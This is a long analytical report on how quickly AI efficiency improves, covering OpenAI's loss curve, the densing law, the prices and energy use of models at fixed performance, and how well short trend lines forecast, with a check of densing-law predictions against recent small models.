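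If effective compute grows by a constant factor each year, the equation predicts that the loss above the floor shrinks by a constant percentage, so the loss should fall by less each year as it approaches the floor. The fall accelerated instead, so something about OpenAI's training changed in early 2026.

The chart does not establish that methods began to improve seven times as fast. Raschka points out that its horizontal axis shows dates and says he would like to see the same plot with training compute. When results are plotted by date, larger training runs and better methods look identical. Readers also can't calculate how much effective compute the new models represent, because OpenAI's floor and exponent are unknown. With κ at 0.063, going from 0.91 to 0.76 takes 17 times as much effective compute if the floor is zero and 250 times as much if it is 0.4.

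The slow period was also unusual. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. Loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, roughly as much as the first fitted line falls over its whole length. GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, had about the same loss as the later GPT-5.5. So the flat stretch partly reflects the model sizes OpenAI chose to build, as well as how good its methods were.

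The LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, solved the problem in about March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once, using a stock of chips that had grown in the meantime. gw offers this as a default hypothesis, not an established fact. It fits the flat stretch well. If it is right, the long-run average of about 0.06 a year since GPT-3.5 is a better guide to the underlying pace than either of METR's two lines, and the steep part will end once OpenAI has used up the backlog of research.

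Anthropic's record gives the idea some support. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, includes the company's own loss curve. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's earlier models had kept improving while OpenAI's had not. The two companies test on different text, so the slopes of their loss curves aren't directly comparable.

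There are also doubts about the measurement. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens after GPT-4, which changes the loss per token unless corrected for. He also mentions that OpenAI admits the test text is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact, and that newer models may do better simply because developers train them on more code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested 19 open models and found that measuring loss on code, web pages and other text gave nearly the same results. That weakens the objection about code, but it doesn't directly check OpenAI's data.

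### Can a rate that changes this much be a law?

Techkoll reports that two broad indexes of capability, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no break in early 2026 to match the sudden change in loss. Both indexes had changed pace earlier. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmarks on one scale, rose 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. OpenAI's loss was barely moving at that time.

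Reinforcement learning explains much of the mismatch. It teaches a model to reason and use tools after pretraining, so pretraining loss by definition doesn't capture its effect. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on the capability index and o3 scored 149. Ivanov also found that, at a fixed loss, the scores of open reasoning models rose by 6.9 points a year. That is about half (95 per cent interval 35 to 75 per cent) of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved.

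METR researchers have offered a possible explanation for why the reverse happened in 2026, when loss improved sharply but capability kept improving at its old pace. Models also differ in how well they use extra reasoning tokens, and OpenAI's models have varied in how much of their ability came from reasoning and how much from pretraining. The capability indexes don't limit how much models write, so they measure the combined effect of both. This explanation has not had much review.

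The trend in training compute has been much less stable than Moore's law, which also changed rate, in 1975, but transistor counts then stayed close to the new rate for about 50 years. The halving time for the compute needed to reach a given capability depends on the size of the training run, on whether data count as part of the method, and on whether the developer is leading or following. In the one direct record from a leading company, the slope changed about sevenfold within four years. The evidence for large models suggests that the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, usually faster than Moore's law would predict. But a specific halving time describes only a particular period and kind of model, and nobody has found a rate constant enough to call a law.

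### Spending compute to save memory

Even a steady rate for training compute would be a poor guide to memory, because developers can trade one for the other. A small model trained on more text can match a larger one trained on less. As in the equation behind the densing law, the loss above the floor has one term that shrinks with the number of parameters and another that shrinks with the number of training tokens. Suppose the exponents in both terms are 0.35, close to the values that researchers have fitted to DeepMind's experiments of 2022. For a given compute budget, the loss is then lowest when the two terms are equal. Call each of them u. If a developer makes the model s times smaller, the first term rises to u × s^0.35, and the second has to fall to u × (2 − s^0.35) to keep the loss the same. The training text must therefore grow by a factor of

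(2 − s^0.35)^(−1/0.35)

and the training compute by that factor divided by s:

| Size of the model | Training text | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Most compute-efficient | 1 | 1 |
| Half | 2.5 times | 1.25 times |
| A quarter | 16 times | 4 times |
| A sixth | 360 times | 60 times |

Halving the memory takes 25 per cent more compute. The compute needed rises quickly with further reductions, and at a little under a seventh of the original size no amount is enough, because the first term alone then equals the whole permitted loss. Training on more of the same text can't change this limit, though better methods or data can.

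Patel and Han note that leading models are trained on up to 100 times more text per parameter than is most efficient for training, because a smaller model saves compute every time somebody uses it. Llama-3-8B was trained on roughly 2,000 tokens per parameter, also about 100 times the ratio of 20 that DeepMind found most efficient. On the simple curve, a model trained at that ratio is a little over four times smaller than an equally capable model trained at the most efficient ratio, but takes about five times the training compute. It therefore needs about a quarter of the memory but has less capability per unit of training compute. Training smaller models on more text is thus one way the densing law's capability density can rise without any improvement in methods.

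Mixture-of-experts models make the opposite trade. In the Alibaba pair, training compute fell 11-fold, but the total number of parameters, which determines how much memory the model needs, fell only from 72.7 billion to 30.5 billion. Compute halved every two months and memory every six months.

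## Price and energy for a fixed level of performance

Developers of closed models rarely publish parameter counts or training budgets, but they publish prices. If competition keeps prices close to running costs, a falling price for the same score suggests that models or chips have become more efficient. Electricity use is another indirect measure, which people can meter on their own machines. Price and electricity use both reflect the combined effect of smaller models, fewer bits per parameter and better chips, so neither measures memory separately.

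### Price per token and price per task

The price of getting a task done has three parts:

price per task = tokens per task × running cost per token × markup

Companies usually quote a price per token, but the cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model writes. A reasoning model may write many times as many tokens as an older model, so it can be cheaper per token and still cost more per task.

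The price per token can also rise while the price of the same result falls. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini at high reasoning effort needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27 per cent. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million for the same result. The number of tokens fell almost ninefold, but each token cost nearly three times as much, so the total cost fell about threefold, equivalent to halving about every five months.

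### From 9-fold to 900-fold a year

An earlier study by Epoch AI used prices per token. For each of six benchmarks, Epoch AI picked several scores and listed the models that set a new low price for reaching each score. It then fitted a line to the logarithm of those prices. The prices fell by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold, or about one halving every two months.

Four of the trends show how much depends on the test and the level. The yearly rates come from the fitted lines, and prices are per million tokens:

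| Level to match | Test | First price | Last price | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | HumanEval (programming) | $3.25, June 2023 | $0.12, December 2024 | 9-fold |
| GPT-4 | GPQA Diamond (science) | $37.50, March 2023 | $0.12, December 2024 | 40-fold |
| GPT-4o | LM Arena (users' votes) | $7.50, May 2024 | $0.18, February 2025 | about 180-fold |
| GPT-4o | GPQA Diamond | $7.50, May 2024 | $0.12, December 2024 | about 900-fold |

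The steepest price decline is based on four models released within seven months. The last is Microsoft's Phi 4, which did much better on GPQA Diamond than its rating from LM Arena's voters would suggest. For GPT-4o's level of performance, the rate of decline is five times lower when users judge the answers. Short periods also give more extreme rates. When Epoch AI left out prices from before January 2024, the median decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year. That could be a real acceleration, but a few months of strong competition could produce the same increase.

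Epoch AI left out reasoning models because their long answers make prices per token misleading. Among the remaining models, the cost of running a whole benchmark fell at similar rates to the price per token. The largest gap was between 200-fold and 400-fold a year. In February 2026, Epoch AI wrote that the study was not ideal evidence, because it omitted reasoning models and was probably unusually vulnerable to developers tuning their models to the tests. Epoch AI estimated the overall trend at very roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year. In September 2026, it reported that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year, halving every three and a quarter months.

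Prices fall much more slowly when performance isn't held fixed. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) sorted models into market tiers and found that token prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. Today's economy models are far better than those from 2023, so these figures exclude most of the improvement in what a buyer gets for a dollar.

### The Price of Progress

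*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) measured the price of running a whole benchmark. The researchers collected token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 using Internet Archive copies of Artificial Analysis' website, and took the lowest price any provider offered. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch AI's tests. The largest set, for GPQA Diamond, has 138 prices for 93 models. The smallest, for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, has 21 prices for 19 models.

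The researchers then fitted

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × log(S ÷ (1 − S)) + β₂ × t

where S is the score as a fraction and t the date in years. The second term accounts for better models costing more, so β₂ gives the yearly change in price at a fixed score. The main analysis kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

| Test | Yearly fall, all models | Yearly fall, open models | Open models, after removing cheaper hardware |
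|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6-fold | 3.2-fold (1.5 to 6.8) |
| AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7-fold | 3.3-fold (1.4 to 7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold (0.7 to 32) | – | – |

The brackets give 90 per cent intervals. The researchers summarise the first column as a fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. The data for SWE-bench Verified are too limited to establish that prices fell.

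The other two columns isolate the contribution of better algorithms. Any company can host an open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the hardware, and price declines should mostly reflect technical progress rather than shrinking profit margins. Dividing out the yearly fall in hardware prices leaves about a threefold price reduction per year from algorithms, which here include better data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs. At that rate, algorithms alone halve the price every seven months, close to the eight-month estimate for training compute and about half as fast as the densing law.

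On AIME, the 11.7-fold fall in price is roughly the product of three factors, which are 3.3 for algorithms, 1.4 for hardware and 2.5 for competition. The researchers infer the competition factor from the gap between the price fall for all models and the fall for open models alone. On GPQA Diamond, that gap is only a factor of 1.2.

To adjust for hardware, Gundlach and colleagues assume that hardware costs fall by 30 per cent a year, a factor of 1.43, but the title of the Epoch AI analysis they cite gives a 30 per cent yearly rise in performance per dollar, a factor of 1.3. Using 1.3 would raise the algorithmic share to about 3.6-fold a year, which hardly changes the conclusion.

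The estimate depends much more on which models are included. Across all open models, including those that were worse value than an earlier one, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than cheaper hardware alone should have produced. The researchers suggest that developers were pursuing other goals, such as speed or skills the test doesn't measure. That is plausible, but including only models that improved on earlier ones also helps produce a falling trend, as selecting record-holders does for the densing law. The threefold figure describes what a careful buyer could get rather than what the average new model offered.

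The rate also varies with the level of performance. Prices fell 31-fold a year among models with the highest GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold a year among those with the lowest. A new capability is often expensive at first because its developer has not yet tried to make it cheaper, so its price can fall steeply early on.

### The best models cost more to run

While the price of reaching any given score fell, the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Newer frontier models were larger or reasoned for longer. Both trends can hold at once. If a token becomes 10 times cheaper but the next improvement takes 100 times as many tokens, the best result costs 10 times as much.

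Among the best-value models, GPQA Diamond scores rose about half as fast when the researchers held the cost of the test constant, so some of the improvement came from spending more. Holding cost constant made much less difference on AIME and SWE-bench Verified. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning made models better at mathematics and programming without directly raising the cost of using them.

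### Intelligence per watt

Electricity use, unlike price, doesn't depend on a company's profit margin. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, therefore divided the share of questions a model answered successfully by the average power its chip drew. They tested more than 20 models with at most 20 billion active parameters, on chips ranging from Apple's M4 Max to Nvidia's data-centre processors. Of the roughly one million queries, 500,000 came from real ChatGPT conversations, 500,000 were reasoning questions, and the rest came from MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. For the conversation queries, an answer counted as successful if a language model judged it at least as good as the answer from Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model.

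For the trend over time, they paired a leading small model with a leading chip for each year:

| Year | Model | Chip | Success rate | Percentage points per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.079 |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.180 |
| 2025 | gpt-oss-120B | Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.418 |

The values in the last column rose 5.3-fold, doubling every 10 months. The paper attributes a factor of 3.1 to better models and a factor of 1.7 to better chips.

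The factor of 3.1 is the ratio of the two success rates, 71.3% to 23.2%. Like doublings of a benchmark score, it does not measure how much ability grew. The success rate also can't keep growing this fast, because a perfect score would be only 1.4 times the 2025 rate. The 10-month doubling time is therefore of little use for a forecast.

The models also used different amounts of memory. At 4 bits per parameter, Mixtral fits on a 24 GB card, while gpt-oss-120B takes 63 GB. Success per watt rose fivefold, but success per gigabyte of parameters hardly changed.

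The energy used for an answer depends on time as well as power, so a chip that draws the same power for half as long uses half the energy. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues divided by energy per query instead of power, the gain was 18-fold, with a factor of 3.1 from models and 5.9 from chips. Models had contributed more than chips when they divided by power. Energy per answer is the better guide to battery life and electricity bills, while power matters more for a thin device that overheats.

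### The chips' share and Moore's law

Taken at face value, the chips' share of the gain was slower than Moore's law per watt and much faster per unit of energy. But the chip chosen for 2023 was already old. Nvidia began selling the Quadro RTX 6000 in 2018, and Apple introduced the M4 Max in 2024. Counting from one launch to the other spreads the gain over about six years instead of two:

| Measure of chip progress | Growth | Doubling time |
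|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | 1.4-fold a year | 2 years |
| Hardware adjustment in *The Price of Progress* | 1.43-fold a year | 1.9 years |
| Performance per dollar since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 1.49-fold a year | 1.7 years |
| Chip share per watt, by the paper's dates | 1.7-fold in two years | 2.6 years |
| Chip share per watt, by launch dates | 1.7-fold in six years | 8 years |
| Chip share per unit of energy, by the paper's dates | 5.9-fold in two years | 9 months |
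| Chip share per unit of energy, by launch dates | 5.9-fold in six years | 2.3 years |

Calculated from the launch dates, the energy figure is close to Moore's law. Part of the improvement may still come from the models. The factor of 5.9 is the 18-fold gain divided by the ratio of success rates, so it may include energy that the newer model saved by using 5.1 billion active parameters per token instead of Mixtral's 13 billion.

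The power readings aren't fully comparable either. The researchers measured the power of only the graphics part of the Mac's chip, whereas Nvidia's tools normally report the power of the whole card, including its memory. They also warn that software readings can be wrong by 10 to 15 per cent.

Performance per dollar has improved at a rate close to Moore's law, but Epoch AI found that the progress came in spurts. Performance per dollar spent on AI chips was nearly flat through mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A rate measured over one or two years therefore depends heavily on whether the period includes a move to a new generation of chips.

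Personal machines also start from a lower level of energy efficiency. Running the same models one query at a time, Nvidia's B200 delivered 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt as Apple's M4 Max, and a data-centre chip from SambaNova delivered up to 7.4 times as much accuracy per unit of energy. The retrospective *From Minions to OpenJarvis* (Saad-Falcon and Narayan, 2026) puts memory bandwidth at around 500 GB a second on Apple's chips and 4,800 to 8,000 GB a second on data-centre chips.

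### What else moves a price

Batching, or processing many requests together, can reduce costs more than a year of progress in models or chips does. In the tests for *Intelligence per Watt*, cloud chips delivered 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per unit of energy when processing 64 queries at once as when processing one. A provider that attracts more customers can therefore cut its price without a better model or chip.

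Better software helps too. According to The Decoder, Nvidia reported serving the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 2.7 times as fast as six months earlier on the same hardware. *The Price of Progress* counts such gains as algorithmic progress, although the model hasn't changed and its parameters still need as much memory. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing capacity could do about 1.8 times as much of this work.

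Profit margins are harder to observe. Epoch AI found no clear evidence that shrinking profits explained the price falls in its first study, but it had not modelled the causes. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) attributes the falls to a more competitive market as well as large gains in efficiency. A company may also sell below cost to win customers. Gundlach and colleagues removed models priced at zero, which they took to be promotions, but this does not catch partial subsidies.

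They also left out some price rises, which generally occurred when cheap providers stopped offering an old model. Leaving them out makes sense for measuring technical progress, but customers who still needed that model had to pay more. Developers of closed models almost never changed the price of an existing model. Their running costs may fall for months before the price of a new release reflects the saving, or they may keep the saving as profit.

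### Dearer memory in 2026

The rise in memory prices since late 2025 should make new servers more expensive, but it has not visibly slowed the fall in the price of AI. Epoch AI estimated the rate of decline at 5-fold to 10-fold in February 2026 and 13-fold in September, but the estimates may use different methods, so they don't show that the fall accelerated. The data in *The Price of Progress* end in November 2025, too early to show whether memory prices had an effect.

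A slowdown would also be hard to see against a trend this steep. Suppose expensive memory doubled the cost of running every model, which is probably too pessimistic because memory is only part of that cost. The doubling would cancel about five months of price declines if prices were otherwise falling 5-fold a year, and less than four months if they were falling 10-fold. Prices would then fall at the old rate again unless memory became even more expensive.

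Nobody appears to have separated the effect of memory costs from other pressures on price. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply, which would let providers charge more regardless of what they paid for memory. A provider can also spread the cost of a server's memory over thousands of customers, while someone who buys a laptop to run a model alone pays for all of the laptop's memory. The memory shortage can therefore make local use more expensive even while the price of the same model in the cloud keeps falling.

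## How well such trends predict

A line can fit past data closely and still forecast badly. The densing law's first trend line accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in its data, but all the models in that data already existed when Xiao and colleagues drew the line. A better test is hindcasting, which means fitting a trend to the early part of a record and comparing its forecast with the later part. Researchers have done this for dozens of technologies with trends like Moore's law, and their results give a rough idea of how far to trust a trend fitted to a short AI record.

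### Forecasting the past

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas on the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. In a generalised Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. In Wright's law, it falls by a constant percentage each time total production to date doubles. Wright's law forecast best, and Moore's law did almost as well. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well, but its extra constant let it fit chance variations that didn't recur. Its forecasts were so erratic that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

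Errors were larger for forecasts further into the future. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents, a factor of 4. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents, a factor of about 28.

*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, describes a study that fitted Moore's law to processor transistor counts from 1970 to 2014 and forecast the next four years. All the later counts fell within the forecast range. The four-year forecast drew on 44 years of data, far more than exists for language models.

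### Horizon and length of record

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for the size of the error. They treat progress as a random walk, in which the logarithm of cost changes each year by an average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks are permanent. The average squared error is then

K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the estimated size of a typical yearly shock, m the number of yearly changes in the record, and τ the number of years ahead. The τ term comes from new shocks after the forecast. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the average rate, a mistake that compounds every year and shrinks as the record grows. The fraction in front allows for K being an estimate too.

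The square root of the formula gives the typical error, here in multiples of K:

| Yearly changes in the record | 1 year ahead | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.9 | 5.8 | 10.2 |
| 16 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 37 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.7 |

Farmer and Lafond checked this with more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies, each based on only five yearly changes. Errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Forecasts based on longer records, of up to 16 yearly changes, had smaller errors.

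These results probably somewhat overstate how well such trends predict. The researchers started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved over the whole record. A forecaster looking at a new technology can't do that, because nobody knows yet which trends will stop.

Rare shocks can also be far larger than the past suggests. In the paper's data, the cost of DRAM fell by about 36 per cent a year, and the standard deviation of the yearly change (K) was 0.38 in natural logarithms. During the shortage of 2026, the average price per bit rose roughly fourfold in a year. That was more than 3.5 standard deviations above a forecast of flat prices, and even further above a forecast that prices would keep falling.

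### A record of two years

The longer version of the densing law covers 26 months, or about two yearly changes. That is far too few to estimate how much the yearly rate varies, so the formula, which needs m above 3, gives no finite answer. Splitting the record into months would supply more data points but would not show whether the average rate stays the same from year to year.

Other technologies can supply the missing estimate of K. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies also have larger shocks, and one of their fitted curves is

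K = 0.51 × (rate of improvement)^0.72

where the rate is in natural logarithms per year. A doubling every 3.5 months is a rate of 2.38, which gives a K of about 0.95. The typical error for a forecast 20 months ahead, leaving out the fraction in front, is then

0.95 × √(1.67 + 1.67² ÷ 2.17) ≈ 1.6

or a factor of five in either direction. The law predicts that the parameters needed for a given score will fall 52-fold in 20 months, so one standard deviation either side runs from about 10-fold to 260-fold.

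This is a crude estimate. The curve comes from the costs of physical products, and the densing law is nearly three times as fast as the fastest of them, DNA sequencing. Using a straight line instead of the curve would give a K almost twice as large, and runs of good and bad years would widen the range further. In the same data, the cost of a transistor has a K of 0.24 and 37 recorded yearly changes, so a forecast ten years ahead has a typical error of a factor of 2.4. A forecast from the densing law is about twice as uncertain after 20 months as the transistor forecast is after ten years.

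### Older software improved in jumps

Software has a much longer history than language models. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each giving exact solutions to one problem, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route. They counted an algorithm as an improvement if it made the number of steps grow more slowly as the problem gets larger.

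They compared the average yearly gain in each family with the gain in processor speed from 1978 to 2017:

| Size of the problem | Families that improved faster than hardware | Gain per year in the median family |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million items | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion items | 43% | 28% |

Nearly half of the families hardly improved at all, while 14 per cent improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year on average. The gain also depends on the size of the problem. The total improvement in finding a point's nearest neighbour in a dataset was 15-fold for a hundred points and about 4 million-fold for a hundred million. The estimates for training compute also depend on scale, since the transformer saves more compute as training runs grow.

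Hardware improved smoothly, but these algorithms improved in large, infrequent jumps. On average, a family of algorithms for the same problem had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. One such problem is arranging a search tree so that lookups are as fast as possible. In 1971 researchers cut the growth in the number of steps from exponential in the size of the tree to proportional to the cube of the size, and then to slightly faster than proportional to the size. No exact method has improved on that growth rate since.

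An average growth rate doesn't show whether progress was steady or came in a single jump. If an algorithm improved a millionfold in one year and did not improve in the other 39, its average over the 40 years would be 41 per cent a year, the pace of Moore's law. A forecast extrapolated from the years around the jump would have been far too high, while one based on the other years would have predicted no improvement.

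Language models may be more predictable than this. Their developers combine many small changes to data, design and training, and averaging over many skills smooths out jumps in any one. But most of the estimated gain in training compute efficiency over a decade came from the transformer alone, so a few large jumps may matter for AI too.

### Straight lines and doublings

Whether AI progress looks exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The index has an arbitrary zero, so a doubled score would not mean that capability had doubled.

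The same progress can be described as a straight line on the index or as very fast exponential growth in effective parameters. Meta released four sizes of its first Llama model on the same day in 2023. The one with 7 billion parameters scores 96 on the index and the one with 65 billion scores 110. That gap is about a year of progress at the frontier, so a year is worth about a ninefold increase in size within that family, or one doubling every 3.7 months. In the Llama 3.1 family, a gap of about 14 points separates the models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, which implies that effective parameters double every two months. Frontier models did not actually grow that much, since much of the gain came from reasoning training.

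Capability can also be measured by task length, the time a person would need for the hardest tasks that a model usually completes. Minutes have a true zero, so a doubling is meaningful. If each additional 14 points on the index multiplied task length by a fixed factor, the straight line would become an exponential in minutes. A forecast of doublings therefore has to name its unit, and the forecaster has to show that the unit matters to the person using the forecast.

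A short record isn't enough to tell which kind of curve fits the index best. A straight line from 137 to 165 passes through 151 at the midpoint, and a curve of constant percentage growth passes through 150.3. That difference is smaller than the uncertainty in individual models' scores, which is several points.

The straight line has had only a brief test on new models. Epoch AI fitted it to models released up to June 2026, using data downloaded on 1 September. The line gives about 165 for the first days of September. According to Epoch AI's *Models*, an Anthropic model released on 1 September scored 164 and an OpenAI model released two days later scored 166. Both scores are close to the line, but the test was easy to pass because the 90 per cent range ran from 162 to 171 and the record before these two models was already about 163. Any new record up to 171 would have counted as a success.

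The best non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year until February 2025. Extending this older trend to September 2026 gives a forecast of about 145, which is 21 points too low, or more than three years of progress at the old rate. The scores before September 2024 showed no sign that the trend would change.

### Forecasts across generations of models

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically on thousands of open models. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated the best score developers could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. To limit the influence of outliers, they drew the curve so that 98 per cent of models would fall below it. They then fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next.

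On four of the six tests, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the share of new models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. In the first comparison, too many new models beat the forecast on the hardest questions in MATH and, to a lesser extent, on the instruction-following test IFEval. The team also tested 2,400 other open models released up to March 2026, a year after the leaderboard behind its main data closed. The best results were still below the old curves, with the main exceptions again in mathematics.

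The apparent lack of progress in getting more knowledge or general reasoning out of a given amount of training compute could easily be due to the test's short periods, most of which were only three months long. If the compute needed for a given score halves every eight months, it falls by less than a quarter in three months, which changes scores very little.

The scoring method matters more. The leaderboard marks those four tests by checking which of the listed answers the model rates as most likely, without letting it write out any reasoning. Models write out their answers for MATH and IFEval, the two tests where the forecasts were less accurate. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best models with 13 billion parameters reach 52 per cent on MMLU-Pro at the end of the data. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, reports 79.1 per cent for a model with 4 billion. The stable curves therefore describe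 how well models answer without writing out their reasoning, and a forecaster who relied on them would have missed most of the benefit of reasoning.

The same study found that model size still matters much more for knowledge than for mathematics. The estimated ceiling for 13-billion-parameter models on the hard MATH questions rose from 3 per cent at the start of the data to 94 per cent at the end, and small models have nearly caught up with large ones on those questions. Large models still have a clear lead on MMLU-Pro.

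### Testing the densing law

The journal version of the densing law uses models released up to April 2025. If capability density kept doubling every 3.5 months, it would have risen 52-fold by December 2026, about 20 months later (2^(20 ÷ 3.5)). Qwen3 32B, released in April 2025, has 32.8 billion parameters, so on this trend a model with about 0.6 billion should now match it.

With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 32B scored 79.8 on MMLU-Pro and 66.8 on GPQA Diamond in the data that Epoch AI collected. The table sets it against smaller models, with scores from Qwen and the model page *MiniCPM5 2B*. The third column gives the size at which the law says a model of that date should match Qwen3 32B:

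| Model | Date | Size the law predicts | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | April 2025 | – | 79.8 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3 4B (updated) | July 2025 | 18 billion | 74.0 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | early 2026 | 4.5 billion | 79.1 | – |
| Qwen3.5 2B | early 2026 | 4.5 billion | 66.5 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | early 2026 | 4.5 billion | 42.3 | 11.9 |
| MiniCPM5 2B | by September 2026 | 1.3 billion | 70.8 | – |

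The law's predictions were good for the first ten months. Qwen3.5 4B came within a point of Qwen3 32B on MMLU-Pro with an eighth of the parameters, almost exactly when the law predicted. On GPQA Diamond, the updated Qwen3 4B had come just as close to Qwen3 32B within about three months, much sooner than predicted.

Since then, models have improved more slowly than the law predicts. A model with 2 billion parameters should have matched Qwen3 32B by about the end of June 2026, but MiniCPM5 2B scores nine points lower on MMLU-Pro. Nanbeige4.2-3B, which has 3 billion parameters, scored 67 per cent on GPQA Diamond in August 2026, but a model only slightly larger had almost reached that score a year before. The best model under 10 billion parameters doesn't seem to have changed either. LLM Reference's *Best Small Language Models Under 10B Parameters (2026)* (2026), a ranking updated in mid-November,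 still puts Qwen3.5 9B first, with 82.5 on MMLU-Pro.

None of these models is near the predicted size of 0.6 billion parameters. The closest in size, Qwen3.5 0.8B, gets barely half of Qwen3 32B's score on MMLU-Pro. It scores 11.9 on GPQA Diamond, where guessing would give 25. Qwen warns that the model is prone to endless reasoning loops, which probably explains the low GPQA score. A better model of that size may have come out since, but it would have to score 37 points higher on MMLU-Pro to match Qwen3 32B.

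If 4 billion parameters is still the smallest size that matches Qwen3 32B on MMLU-Pro, the number of parameters needed has fallen eightfold in 20 months instead of the forecast 52-fold. It has halved every six and a half months, still nearly four times as fast as Moore's law. The forecast missed by a factor of six, only a little more than one standard deviation as estimated from other technologies. The miss is therefore weak evidence that the underlying trend has slowed, and stronger evidence that a 26-month record can't support a forecast this precise.

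The comparison isn't a strict test of the law because Xiao and colleagues stated it for base models without long reasoning. The scores also come from different testers, and any tuning of small models to the benchmarks would make the law look more accurate than it is.

The result also depends on the skill tested. Liquid AI's LFM2.5-230M follows instructions about as well as Llama 3.1 8B on IFEval, according to The Kaitchup's *This Week in Open Models* (2026). It is 35 times smaller and came out 23 months later, so the size needed for that score halved about every four and a half months. MiniCPM5 2B scored 86.5 on the 2025 AIME, so its weakness on MMLU-Pro doesn't extend to competition mathematics. The law's predictions have been least accurate on a test that requires a lot of knowledge, which fits the evidence on stored facts.

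Among the smallest models, progress may have been slower still. In the Compact Language Model Index's *Small language model evaluation*, Qwen2.5 0.5B from September 2024 shares first place with a model from July 2025 that is about 30 per cent smaller. At that rate, the model size needed for the same score would halve every 20 months. But the index comes from a little-known group and may leave out better models, so it deserves little weight.

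### Did planning keep Moore's law going?

A common explanation for the regularity of Moore's law is that the chip industry planned around it, which helped the forecast come true. Each new generation of chips needs new lithography machines, chemicals, design software and factories, which come from different companies and must be ready at the same time. From the early 1990s until 2016, the industry published shared roadmaps of what each generation would need and when. Companies expected to lose customers if they fell behind this schedule, and they could not get ahead of it because the machines they needed would not yet have been on sale.

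The data give this some support. A straight-line fit in Farmer and Lafond predicts yearly shocks of about 0.40 for a technology that improved as fast as the transistor. The transistor's actual shocks were 0.24, so its costs fell unusually smoothly. The same roadmaps covered DRAM, but its shocks of 0.38 were about normal for its rate of improvement, perhaps because of gluts and shortages.

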